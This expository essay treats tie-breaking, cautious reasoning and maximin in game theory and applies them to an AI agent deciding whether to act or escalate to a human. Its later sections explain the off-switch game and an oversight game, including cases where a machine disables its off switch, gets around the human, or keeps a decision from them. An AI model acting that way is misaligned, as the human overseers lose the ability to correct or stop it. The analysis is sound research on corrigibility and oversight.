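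Tranaes (1998), in *Tie-Breaking in Games of Perfect Information*, uses this idea to narrow the set of SPEs. He keeps those in which players break ties based on how their choices would work as threats or promises, and proves that every finite game with perfect information has at least one such equilibrium. Bhagat and colleagues describe the condition as requiring that no player can gain by using a tie to influence someone's earlier choice. Under this description, (Act, Block) fails in G1 because the human could gain 1 by promising to approve. In the apple game, the equilibrium in which the proposer keeps both apples fails because the responder could gain one apple by threatening to refuse.

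In G2, however, the agent's tie is at the root, so there is no earlier choice to influence, and both SPEs remain. The escalation default, by contrast, settles G2 but leaves G1 open.

### Assuming a friendly follower

The agent in G1 has to predict how the human will break a tie. Economists and computer scientists study this problem in *Stackelberg* games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing a best reply. If the leader commits to randomising, the follower sees the probabilities but not the result. In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and in a *weak* one, against the leader.

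Write *B*(*x*) for the follower's best replies to a commitment *x*, and *u*(*x*, *r*) for the leader's payoff if the follower chooses reply *r*. The most the leader can get under each assumption is

strong: the maximum over *x* of [ the maximum of *u*(*x*, *r*) over *r* in *B*(*x*) ],

weak: the supremum over *x* of [ the minimum of *u*(*x*, *r*) over *r* in *B*(*x*) ].

The second line has a supremum because the leader may be able to get arbitrarily close to the value without reaching it.

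With the agent as leader, the strong value of G1 is 3 and the weak value is 2. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) counts a leader's strategy as part of a Stackelberg equilibrium if it is optimal for at least one way the follower might break ties, so both acting and escalating qualify. In G2 both values are 2. The strong and weak conventions apply only to the follower's ties, so they don't resolve a leader's own indifference.

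Most of this literature assumes friendly followers. De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018), in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*, object that this assumption is unlikely to hold in real applications. It seems especially unlikely to hold when the follower is an attacker, as in airport security.

The usual defence is that the leader doesn't need a friendly follower, because she can break the tie herself at almost no cost. Suppose the agent in G1 promises the human a payment of 0.1 for approving. After an escalation, approving now leads to (2.9, 2.1) and blocking to (0, 2). The human strictly prefers to approve, and the agent escalates because 2.9 is more than 2. A payment of 0.01 would work as well and leave the agent with 2.99. By assuming a friendly human, the agent overestimates its payoff only by the size of the smallest payment that works. (The promise must be binding,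 since the agent would rather not pay once the human has approved.)

In many Stackelberg games, the leader doesn't need to pay to break the follower's tie, because she can shift the probabilities of her own actions. Suppose a guard spends a share *q* of her time at site X and the rest at site Y. An intruder knows *q* but not where she is. A successful break-in is worth 1 to him at either site, and causes her employer a loss of 4 at X or 1 at Y. The intruder succeeds with probability 1 − *q* at X and *q* at Y, so he is indifferent when *q* is 1/2. The expected loss is then 0.5 if he chooses Y and 2 if he chooses X. The guard can avoid the risk of the larger loss by setting *q* to 0.51, which makes him strictly prefer Y and brings the expected loss to 0.51.

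*Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) concludes from this kind of adjustment that assuming a friendly follower is "essentially without loss of generality". Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) make this claim precise in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*. The leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which in generic games is a single number, so the strong and weak values are equal.

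### When the leader can't break the tie

G1 is not generic. The agent can escalate with any probability, but after an escalation the human still gets 2 from both actions. The agent can't make the human prefer one of them by changing its own strategy, so the interval runs from 2 to 3. It would have to change the human's payoffs, which it might be unable to do for several reasons.

The proposer may have nothing to offer that the human values, or nothing small enough. In the apple game, the smallest thing the proposer can add to an offer of none is a whole apple, which is half of the total. The rules may also forbid payments. There is a good reason to forbid them in a review process, because a payment of 0.1 for approval would also outweigh a genuine reason to block that was worth 0.05 to the reviewer.

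Practical constraints can have the same effect even if the leader could in principle break the tie by shifting probabilities. Suppose the guard's only options are to divide her time evenly or stay at one site. If she assumes a friendly intruder, she divides her time evenly and expects a loss of 0.5. If she assumes a hostile one, she would lose 2 with an even split, so she does better to stay at X and lose 1 at Y. Her best schedule therefore depends on how the intruder breaks a tie. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, note that the same problem arises in security games where the defender's schedules must meet additional constraints.

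They also show that a small adjustment, when available, may leave the leader exposed. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium *unstable* if the follower has another best reply that gives the leader less. If we fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a single best commitment, and it is either pure or unstable. If we draw both players' payoffs at random, the best commitment is either pure and stable or randomised and unstable.

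The guard's problem shows why randomised commitments tend to end up at ties. As long as the intruder chooses Y, the expected loss is *q*, so the guard reduces *q* until the intruder is about to switch to X. More generally, while the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff is linear in her probabilities, so she gains by moving them in some direction until she reaches a pure strategy or a point where the follower is indifferent.

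The harm from an unfavourable reply is not usually negligible either. Bulinski and colleagues draw the leader's payoffs uniformly between −*W* and *W*, and define the gap as the most she can lose if the follower switches to another best reply. For large *W*, the probability that the best commitment is randomised and has a gap of at most Δ is no more than a constant times Δ/*W*.

So a leader who moves only slightly away from the tie relies on the follower to notice a slight difference. *Robust Stackelberg equilibrium* drops this assumption. It lets the follower choose any reply within δ of his best, and assumes he chooses the one that is worst for the leader. If δ is 0.1, the guard has to make Y better than X for the intruder by more than 0.1. The difference is 2*q* − 1, so *q* has to exceed 0.55, and the expected loss rises to about 0.55. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) shows that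 the tie-breaking rule can again affect the leader's payoff in this setting, although it generically doesn't when the follower optimises exactly.

### Committing to be friendly or hostile

The strong and weak conventions are assumptions about one player. Bhagat and colleagues instead let each of two players commit publicly to being friendly or hostile at every tie, in a game with many moves. Alice and Bob take turns removing pebbles from a heap until it is too small for another move. The number removed on each turn must belong to a fixed set. Each player keeps the pebbles she or he removes and wants as many as possible.

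Suppose the heap has 14 pebbles and the allowed numbers are 3 and 5. Alice moves first and ends up with 8 pebbles whichever number she starts with. If she takes 5, Bob takes 5 and Alice takes 3, which leaves Bob with 5 pebbles and one that nobody gets. If she takes 3, Bob takes 3, Alice takes 5, and Bob takes the last 3, for a total of 6. A friendly Alice therefore starts with 3 and a hostile one with 5.

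In games with exactly two allowed numbers, each player gets at least as much when both are friendly as when both are hostile, whatever the size of the heap. The proof of this main theorem relies on a stronger result, which the paper calls *monotonicity*. If both players are friendly and one becomes hostile, her own total stays the same and the other player's total stays the same or falls. If both are hostile and one becomes friendly, she loses nothing and the other may gain. When the larger number is at least twice the smaller, tie-breaking makes no difference.

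In these games a player's rule never affects her own payoff, unlike in G1 and the apple game. That changes with three or more allowed numbers. With 4, 5 and 9 and a heap of 61, the totals for (Alice, Bob) are:

| | Bob is friendly | Bob is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is friendly | (33, 28) | (32, 29) |
| Alice is hostile | (33, 28) | (32, 27) |

Bob gains a pebble by being hostile, but only because Alice is friendly. If he is friendly, she can get 33 by starting with 5 or 9, but only 32 by starting with 4. If he is hostile at later ties, starting with 5 or 9 also gets her only 32, so all three moves tie. She then takes 4 because she is friendly and that move is best for him.

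Being hostile can also lower a player's own total. When the allowed numbers are 3, 8, 11 and 13, the heap is 36 and both players are friendly, Alice starts with 8 and the totals are 22 for her and 14 for Bob. If Bob is hostile instead, starting with 8 would give Alice only 21, so she starts with 11, which still gives her 22 but leaves Bob with 13.

Bhagat and colleagues conjecture that mutual friendliness is never worse for either player than mutual hostility, however many numbers are allowed. They found no counterexample in tests of 200 random sets of each size from three to ten, with numbers up to 25 and heaps up to 300. They also compared these rules with always taking the larger or the smaller number at a tie, and found no pair of rules that was best for both players in every game.

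The paper fixes each player's rule in advance and leaves the choice between rules to other models. The table shows what could go wrong if Alice and Bob chose their rules simultaneously before playing with the heap of 61. Alice would face another tie, because both of her rules give her the same total whatever Bob chooses. Bob wants to be hostile if she is friendly and friendly if she is hostile. There are therefore two pure Nash equilibria, one for each of Alice's rules, and she gets 32 in one and 33 in the other.

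### Defaults that remove equilibria

In a finite game with perfect information, a tie-breaking rule can't eliminate every subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the rule can be applied at every tie during backward induction. When players move simultaneously, a default for indifferent players can remove many equilibria, and sometimes all of them.

When three or more people vote at once in an election and the candidate with the most votes wins, any candidate can win in a Nash equilibrium, even one whom everybody dislikes. If all the others vote for that candidate, a single voter can't change the result, so she is indifferent and may as well do the same.

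Desmedt and Elkind (2010), in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, add a tiny penalty for voting, too small to deter anyone whose vote would improve the result, so voters abstain when their votes make no difference. This removes the equilibria in which everyone votes for a disliked candidate. A candidate can win outright in a pure equilibrium only if every voter ranks that candidate first, and then exactly one person votes.

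Often no pure equilibrium is left. Suppose two voters prefer candidate A and one prefers B, and the election is invalid if nobody votes, which all of them want to avoid. If only one A supporter votes, the B supporter votes too and forces a tie, which a lottery would decide. The other A supporter then votes to break it. Now the B supporter's vote is useless, so she abstains. One of the A supporters can then abstain as well, which again leaves only one A supporter voting.

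The default also doesn't remove every bad equilibrium. In one of Desmedt and Elkind's examples, all four voters rank A first, but two vote for B and two for C, and a lottery breaks the tie. If a B voter switched to A, C would win outright, and she prefers the lottery to that. The C voters are in the same position, so no one switches and A loses.

An SPE does exist if people vote one after another and see the earlier votes, and with two candidates the one the majority prefers always wins. If the two A supporters move first, both have to vote, and the B supporter abstains. If the B supporter moves first, she and the first A supporter abstain, and the second A supporter casts the only vote. With three or more candidates, a voter may even vote for the candidate she likes least.

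Combining a default with a priority rule can also leave a game without a pure equilibrium. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (2014) considers voters who abstain when their votes don't matter, in elections where a fixed order of the candidates settles ties. The first candidate in that order wins if nobody votes. But if some voters rank him first and others don't, there is no pure equilibrium. An opponent votes for someone else, a supporter votes to restore the tie, the opponent abstains because her vote is now useless, and then the supporter abstains too, which starts the cycle again. The problem goes away if an election without votes is invalid.

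A default can be very useful in *mechanism design*, the study of how to choose the rules of a game so that its equilibria have desired outcomes. Suppose a planner wants to choose an outcome that depends on the participants' preferences, which they all know but she doesn't. If she asks each participant to report the whole group's preferences and acts on a unanimous report, a unanimous lie can be an equilibrium, because a single participant who told the truth would be outvoted and gain nothing.

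Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call a person *partially honest* if she strictly prefers to tell the truth whenever it leads to an outcome at least as good for her as lying would, but still lies when she gains by it. In their mechanism, each person reports everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. If all, or all but one, report the same preferences and the same outcome, and the planner considers that outcome acceptable for those preferences, the mechanism selects it. Otherwise, whoever names the largest number picks the outcome.

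A unanimous lie can't be an equilibrium if even one participant is partially honest. If she switches to the truth, the others still agree and the outcome doesn't change, so she prefers to switch. If the participants disagree, almost any of them can pick the outcome by naming a larger number, so the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those that all but at most one of them like best.

Dutta and Sen conclude that with three or more people, at least one of them partially honest, the planner can achieve any goal that satisfies a condition called *No Veto Power*. This condition requires an outcome to count as acceptable whenever everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks it first. Without partial honesty, the goal must also satisfy a much more restrictive condition that Eric Maskin identified. The planner doesn't need to know who the partially honest person is. A version of the result holds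 even if one particular person is honest only with a small probability.

A weak preference for honesty has so much influence because the mechanism deliberately makes people indifferent. When everyone makes the same report, no one can change the outcome alone, so a person can tell the truth without getting a worse result. This is harder to arrange with only two people, because when their reports conflict, there is no majority to show the planner which one is false. Dutta and Sen find that some goals then can't be achieved even if both people are partially honest.

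## Worst-case reasoning about later ties

A player who moves before someone else's tie often doesn't know how the other player will break it. Megiddo suggests that she make a tentative choice for each of two scenarios, one in which the other player is friendly and one in which he is unfriendly. In G1 the two scenarios lead to different choices, so she still has to settle on one.

A cautious player can choose without forming a view of the other player's motives. She takes the action whose worst possible payoff for her is highest, a rule economists call *maximin*. Her choice depends on which later moves she counts as possible. In a working paper from September 2026, Seven compares three versions of cautious backward induction, which differ only on this point.

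### Which later moves to guard against

Suppose player *i* is about to move at node *h*, and let *D* list the actions that she considers possible at every later node. For each of her own actions *a*, she finds the lowest payoff she could get if all later moves come from *D*:

*m*(*h*, *a*) = the minimum of *p*ᵢ(*z*) over all endpoints *z* that *D* allows after *a*.

She then chooses an action for which *m*(*h*, *a*) is highest. If several actions share the highest value, the rule allows all of them.

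If *D* contains every legal action, this is ordinary maximin. Seven builds smaller sets from the actions that backward induction could pick. *B*(*x*) is the set of actions that the mover at *x* takes in at least one pure SPE of the subgame starting at *x*.

- *Actionwise caution* counts every action in *B*(*x*) as possible at each later node *x*.
- *Recursive caution* counts the actions in *B*(*x*) and also any other action that recursive caution itself recommends at *x*.
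- *Recursive-consistent caution* counts only the actions that it recommends itself at *x*.

We can compute all three by working backwards from the end of the game, and each recommends at least one action at every node. If backward induction produces no ties, all three recommend the unique SPE.

### Stopping or continuing

The rules give different results in Seven's four-node game, which appeared earlier. Player 1 moves at nodes 1 and 3, and player 2 at nodes 2 and 4. The payoffs from stopping at nodes 1 to 4 are (2.5, 0), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3), and continuing at node 4 gives (3, 3). Player 1 gets 3 in both pure SPEs. In one, everyone always continues. In the other, player 1 continues at node 1 and the players would stop at every later node.

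At node 4, player 2 gets 3 either way, so every rule allows both actions. At node 3, player 1 gets 2 by stopping and might get 0 by continuing, so every rule recommends stopping. At node 2, player 2 gets 2 by stopping. If she continued, player 1 might stop at node 3 and leave her with 1, so every rule recommends stopping.

The rules give different results at node 1. Under recursive-consistent caution, player 1 expects player 2 to stop at node 2. Continuing then gives her 3, which is more than 2.5, so she continues. Under actionwise caution, she treats both stopping and continuing as possible at nodes 2, 3 and 4, because each action occurs there in some SPE. The worst path runs through nodes 2 and 3 and ends when player 2 stops at node 4, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0. She therefore stops at node 1, although she continues in every pure SPE. She also stops under recursive caution, because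 all its recommendations at the later nodes are in *B*.

No SPE contains the path that ends in 0. Player 1 would continue at node 3 only if she expected player 2 to continue at node 4, but on this path player 2 stops there. The path combines player 1's move from one equilibrium with player 2's move from the other. It also includes player 1's own choice to continue at node 3. Resolving to stop at node 3 wouldn't change her decision, because player 2 might still continue at node 2, and player 1 would then get 2 instead of 2.5.

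Guarding against such a path can make sense if the players may have different equilibria in mind. Player 1 might continue at node 3, expecting player 2 to continue too, and player 2, who is indifferent, might stop. But someone who assumes all the players follow the same SPE has no reason to stop at node 1.

Adding a fifth node to the game shows how actionwise caution differs from recursive caution. Suppose player 2 moves first, at node 0, and gets 0.5 if she stops. She continues in both pure SPEs of this longer game.

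| First node of the game | Mover | Pure SPEs | Actionwise | Recursive | Recursive-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Player 1 | Stop or continue | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 2 | Player 2 | Stop or continue | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 1 | Player 1 | Continue | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| 0 | Player 2 | Continue | Continue | Stop | Continue |

Under actionwise caution, player 2 assumes that player 1 will continue at node 1, as in every SPE. Her worst payoff from continuing is then 1, so she continues. Under recursive caution, she considers that player 1 might stop at node 1 out of caution and leave her with nothing, so she takes the 0.5.

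Actionwise caution can therefore give a player less than the worst case she calculated. If both players follow it, player 2 continues at node 0, expecting at least 1, but player 1 stops at node 1 and player 2 gets 0. Under recursive caution, players avoid this mistake by taking each other's caution into account, but play leaves the SPE path one move earlier.

### Why recursive-consistent caution stays within the equilibria

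Every outcome that recursive-consistent caution allows is a pure SPE outcome. Seven proves this by working backwards. At a last decision node, the rule recommends the mover's best actions, so the claim holds there. At an earlier node, suppose the claim holds in the subgame after each of the mover's actions. Let *a* be an action the rule recommends, *w* its worst-case payoff, and *z* any outcome the rule allows after *a*. The mover gets at least *w* from *z*. Every other action has a worst-case payoff of at most *w*, or the rule would have recommended that action instead.

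We can construct an SPE that leads to *z*. After *a*, the players follow an SPE that ends in *z*. After any other action, they follow one that ends in the mover's worst outcome among those the rule allows there. The mover gets at least *w* from *a* and at most *w* from any other action, so *a* is optimal and *z* is an SPE outcome. The same step works at every node up to the root.

We can't use this construction for actionwise caution at node 1. Stopping would be optimal only if some SPE of the remaining game gave player 1 at most 2.5, but they all give her 3.

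Recursive-consistent caution doesn't always lead to a good equilibrium. In the four-node game it leads to (3, 2), while the other SPE gives (3, 3). Player 2's caution at node 2 lowers her payoff by 1 without raising player 1's.

### Guarding against irrational moves

Ordinary maximin comes from the study of zero-sum games, where an opponent who hurts you helps himself. In other games, it can make a player guard against moves that other players have no reason to make. In Seven's example, player 1 can stop, which gives payoffs of (1, 0), or continue, after which player 2 chooses between (2, 2) and (−1, 0). An ordinary maximin player stops to avoid −1, although player 2 would have to give up 2 to cause that outcome. Under Seven's three rules, player 1 ignores that move and continues.

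Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, makes the same complaint about maximin but proposes a different remedy, the *optimin* criterion. When players tacitly agree on a strategy profile, each player's worst case is the least she could get if the others either keep to the agreement or deviate in ways that strictly raise their own payoffs. A profile is an optimin point if no other profile improves one player's worst case without lowering someone else's. Ismail sums up the idea as a rule against harming yourself to harm others.

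The restriction can greatly increase the payoff players can count on. In one of Ismail's games, every action guarantees only 0 under ordinary maximin, and the only Nash equilibrium pays each player 5. The optimin point pays each player 100. Either player could get 105 by deviating, but the other would still get 100. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) shows more generally that, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some optimin point guarantees each player at least her equilibrium payoff against profitable deviations by others.

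### Two senses of "conservative"

In G1, approving and blocking are both best for the human, so under any of Seven's rules the agent treats both as possible. Escalating could give it 0 and acting guarantees 2, so it acts. The outcome is (2, 1), as in the equilibrium (Act, Block). If the human would have approved, each of them gets 1 less than if the agent had escalated. Neither finds out, because the game ends before the human can choose.

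In G2 the human strictly prefers to approve, so the agent doesn't count a block as possible. Acting and escalating therefore both guarantee 2, and Seven's rules allow both. An ordinary maximin agent does count a block as possible, so it acts because escalating could then yield 0. An agent could also apply recursive-consistent caution first and then use the escalation default to break any remaining tie. It would act in G1 and escalate in G2.

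"Conservative" can describe an agent that protects its own payoff or one that leaves decisions to a human. In G1 the two policies conflict. The agent protects its payoff by keeping the decision from the human, whose choice it can't predict, but the human then gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by deciding. A designer who asks for a conservative agent has to specify which kind.

Optimin and Seven's rules lead to opposite choices in G1, although both restrict the worst case to reasonable behaviour. If the players agree on (Escalate, Approve), the human can't gain by blocking, so a block doesn't count as a threat and the agent's worst case is 3. This profile gives each player the highest payoff in the game, which makes it the only optimin point, and the same is true in G2. The choice depends on whether an indifferent player might switch. Ismail's informal rule doesn't settle this, because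 a human who blocks in G1 harms the agent without harming herself. The formal definition excludes such a block because it counts only strict gains.

An agent can also be both cautious and deferential. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised learning agent that judges its plans by their worst case and can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.

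To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. With a suitable β, the agent is also very unlikely ever to be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if the designers couldn't specify that event. The proofs assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models, and the calculations are generally too demanding to carry out.

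This agent defers because it evaluates its own plan by the worst case and the mentor's by a random draw. In G1, Seven's rules apply the worst case to the human's decision, and acting carries no risk. An agent that handled G1 in Cohen and Hutter's way would escalate at least some of the time, because it would sometimes draw a human who approves.

### Whose worst case?

So far the agent has considered its own worst case. If it works on the human's behalf, the human's worst case may matter more. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, links maximin to social norms that demand prudence from people who make decisions for others. The table gives the worst-case payoffs under recursive-consistent caution, which allows a block in G1 but not in G2.

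| Payoff the agent considers | G1: Act | G1: Escalate | G2: Act | G2: Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The human's | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| The sum of both | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

An agent that considers only the human's payoff escalates in both games. It would escalate in G2 even if it allowed for a mistaken block, since escalating would still give the human 1 rather than 0. But Seven's theorem no longer applies, because it requires each player to use her own payoff. In G1 the agent may end up in (Escalate, Block), which is not an equilibrium.

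If the agent's real goal is to maximize the human's payoff, though, the payoffs listed for the agent are wrong. Once they are replaced with the human's, ordinary backward induction is enough. In the revised G1, the agent gets 1 from acting and 2 from escalating, whatever the human does. In the revised G2, it gets 0 from acting and 3 from escalating. The human's tie in G1 no longer affects the agent, so the agent no longer needs to be cautious.

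In intermediate cases, the choice depends on how much weight the agent gives the human's payoff. If the agent adds *w* times the human's payoff to its own, acting in G1 is worth 2 + *w* and escalating is worth 2*w* at worst. A cautious agent therefore escalates only if *w* is greater than 2. This calculation assumes that we can compare the two players' payoffs on a single scale.

Even an agent with complete concern for the human's payoff wouldn't always defer. Like the weak form of payoff dominance, such concern would favour acting in G2 if acting gave the human more than 3, and it depends on what the agent knows about the human's payoffs. If the agent thought that acting might give the human either 0 or 4, it would compare the worst case, 0, with 3 and escalate.

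The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to compare the positions of different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes his thought experiment, in which parties choose among conceptions of justice without knowing what position they will occupy in society. Rawls argued that they would therefore try to make the worst position as good as possible. Applied to equilibria, his criterion selects the one in which the worse-off player gets the most. In G1 that player gets 2 in (Escalate, Approve) and 1 in (Act, Block). In G2 the worse-off player gets 2 with escalation and 0 without it. So maximin across people favours escalation in both games, while maximin across later moves makes the agent act in G1.

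### When the odds are known

A cautious agent ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose the human in G1 approves 99% of escalations. Escalating is then worth 2.97 on average, but the agent still acts and gets 2. It would do the same if an approved escalation were worth 1,000. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that Rawls should not have relied on it.

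Rawls thought maximin reasonable only when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above what they can guarantee, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. G1 may meet the first condition, since the agent can't tell from a tie what the human will do. It doesn't clearly meet the other two. The agent would gain 1 from an approved escalation and lose 2 from a blocked one, so the possible gain is half the possible loss, and nothing in the game makes a payoff of 0 intolerable.

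Hubin (1980) adds that ignorance of the probabilities doesn't by itself justify maximin, because there are other ways to choose under ignorance. An agent could minimise its largest possible regret, which is how far its payoff might fall short of the best available. In G1, the largest regret is 1 for acting and 2 for escalating, so the agent acts. If an approved escalation were worth 1,000, the largest regret would be 998 for acting and 2 for escalating, so the agent would escalate.

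We could instead treat every case as equally likely. Hubin objects that this principle leads to contradictions if we apply it without restriction. The results depend on how we divide up the cases, as they did under random tie-breaking. Maximin doesn't have this problem, since the worst payoff from escalating is 0 however many ways there are to approve.

An agent that has some evidence but no exact odds can consider a set of probabilities and maximise the lowest expected payoff across the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989 work that Ismail discusses. If the agent in G1 thinks the chance of approval is between 0.7 and 0.95, escalating is worth at least 2.1, so the agent escalates. If the range starts at 0.5, escalating is worth only 1.5 in the worst case, so the agent acts. A range from 0 to 1 gives ordinary maximin, and a single number gives the ordinary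 average. The parameter β similarly adjusts how pessimistic Cohen and Hutter's agent is. They cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Seven's rules also have the drawback of treating a tiny preference as a guarantee. If the human's payoff from approving in G1 rises from 2 to 2.001, the agent stops counting a block as possible, and its worst payoff from escalating jumps from 0 to 3. It would be odd for a cautious agent to risk 2 on a preference worth 0.001. A more robust rule would also guard against blocks that reduce the human's payoff only slightly, much as robust Stackelberg equilibrium does.

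Worst-case reasoning can make a player prefer not to receive information. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player can bet that the next ball will be black or yellow, which wins with probability 2/3, or that it will be red or yellow, whose probability of winning could be as low as 1/3. If she judges bets by their worst case, she chooses black or yellow.

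Now suppose she learns whether the ball is yellow before she bets. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, red has a chance of at least 1/3, but black might have no chance at all, so she bets on red or yellow. Viewed from the start, this plan guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning instead of 2/3, so she would rather commit before learning anything. Such a planner may therefore have a reason not to ask a question even when the answer is free. Siniscalchi (2011) analyses planners like this and finds a basic trade-off between acquiring information and making commitments.

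## Game models of an agent that can ask a human

A planner who judges options by their worst case may turn down free information, but an agent that maximises its average payoff never loses by receiving it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this fact to explain why a machine might let a human switch it off. The agents in G1 and G2 have their own payoffs, whereas the machine in this game shares the human's payoff but is uncertain what it is. The human's decision gives the machine information about that payoff.

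### The value of waiting

The machine is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human. She knows *U*, but she can't write her preferences down for the machine, which has only a probability distribution over the possible values. The machine moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields *U*. This includes disabling its off switch or getting around her in some other way.
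- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her what it proposes and wait. She then either permits the action, which yields *U*, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

Both players get the same payoff. A human who makes no mistakes permits the action if *U* is positive and switches the machine off if *U* is negative, so waiting yields the larger of *U* and 0. If the machine doesn't wait, it has to choose between acting and switching off on the basis of the average. The value of waiting is therefore

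E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose *U* is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, which is better than the 0 from switching off. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting.

The value of waiting can't be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that it is strictly positive whenever the machine thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the machine is very confident. If the probability of harm in the example were 1% instead of 20%, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9.

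### The tie under certainty

The machine gains nothing by waiting if it is certain of *U*. If it is sure that *U* is 10, it expects 10 from acting and 10 from waiting. If it is sure that *U* is −20, switching itself off and waiting both yield 0. It also gains nothing by waiting if it is sure only of the sign of *U*, because it already knows what the human will decide.

If the machine's belief is correct, the tie is harmless, since the players have the same payoffs and are indifferent between the same things. But suppose the machine is certain that *U* is 10 when *U* is really −20. It is still indifferent between acting and waiting, so it has no reason to defer, even though waiting would spare the human a loss of 20.

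This tie resembles the one in G2, where the agent is indifferent and the human is not. The escalation default would make the machine wait. But the tie is just as fragile as in G2. If the machine is certain that *U* is 10 and thinks the human will switch it off by mistake with probability *e*, waiting is worth only 10(1 − *e*), so it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for a machine that is certain of *U* only if the human always decides correctly.

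Uncertainty about *U* doesn't help either if the human's decision doesn't depend on *U*. Suppose she permits 90% of proposals, good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the example, which is less than the 4 from acting. Whatever the percentage, waiting yields a weighted average of the machine's payoffs from acting and from switching off, which can't exceed the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a 2015 result by Nate Soares and others, who tried to adjust an agent's payoffs so that it would accept being switched off, and could at best make it indifferent.

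### What human error changes

Real humans make mistakes, but their decisions still depend on *U*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. This makes it possible to calculate the value of waiting for any belief about *U* and any error rates.

In the example, suppose the human blocks a good action with probability *e*₁ and permits a bad one with probability *e*₂. Waiting is then worth

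0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*₁) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*₂ = 8 − 8*e*₁ − 4*e*₂.

Acting is still worth 4, so the machine waits if 2*e*₁ + *e*₂ is less than 1. If the human stops every bad action, the machine waits even if she also blocks almost half of the good ones. If she permits everything, waiting and acting are again worth the same. If the two error rates are equal, the machine waits as long as they are below 1/3.

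A more confident machine tolerates fewer errors. When the probability of harm is 1%, it waits only if the common error rate is below about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes behave this way. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a clear task, and showing the toddler a large off switch would be irresponsible.

People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the human permit the action with probability

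π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means more errors. If β is 10, she permits the action 73% of the time when it is worth 10 and 12% of the time when it is worth −20. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, so the machine waits. If β is 20, waiting is worth about 3.9 and the machine acts.

If the machine's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of waiting is

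σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*),

where π′ is the slope of π and *C* is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if the human overruled it equally often but at random. The first term is the benefit of her decisions depending on *U*, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a designer could strengthen the machine's incentive to wait by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but that this reduced the average payoff because the machine made less use of what it knew. They tested this in a version of the game where the machine gets a noisy signal of what the human wants. The payoff was highest when the machine was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, and the loss from exaggerating was larger when it had more actions to choose from. They also note that the human's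 decision is the only source of information in their game. If the machine could learn about *U* in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### When the human may not be paying attention

In the off-switch game, the human considers every proposal the machine sends her. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead treats her attention as a choice. It starts with an agent that has a fixed way of selecting actions and adds a layer that decides whether to carry them out. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The table shows what happens next.

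| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human may replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human can't stop an agent that chooses to play instead of asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

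In the main version, both players get the same reward at each step:

*r* = −λ × [an unsafe action is carried out] − *c*ₐ × [the agent asks] − *c*ₒ × [the human oversees].

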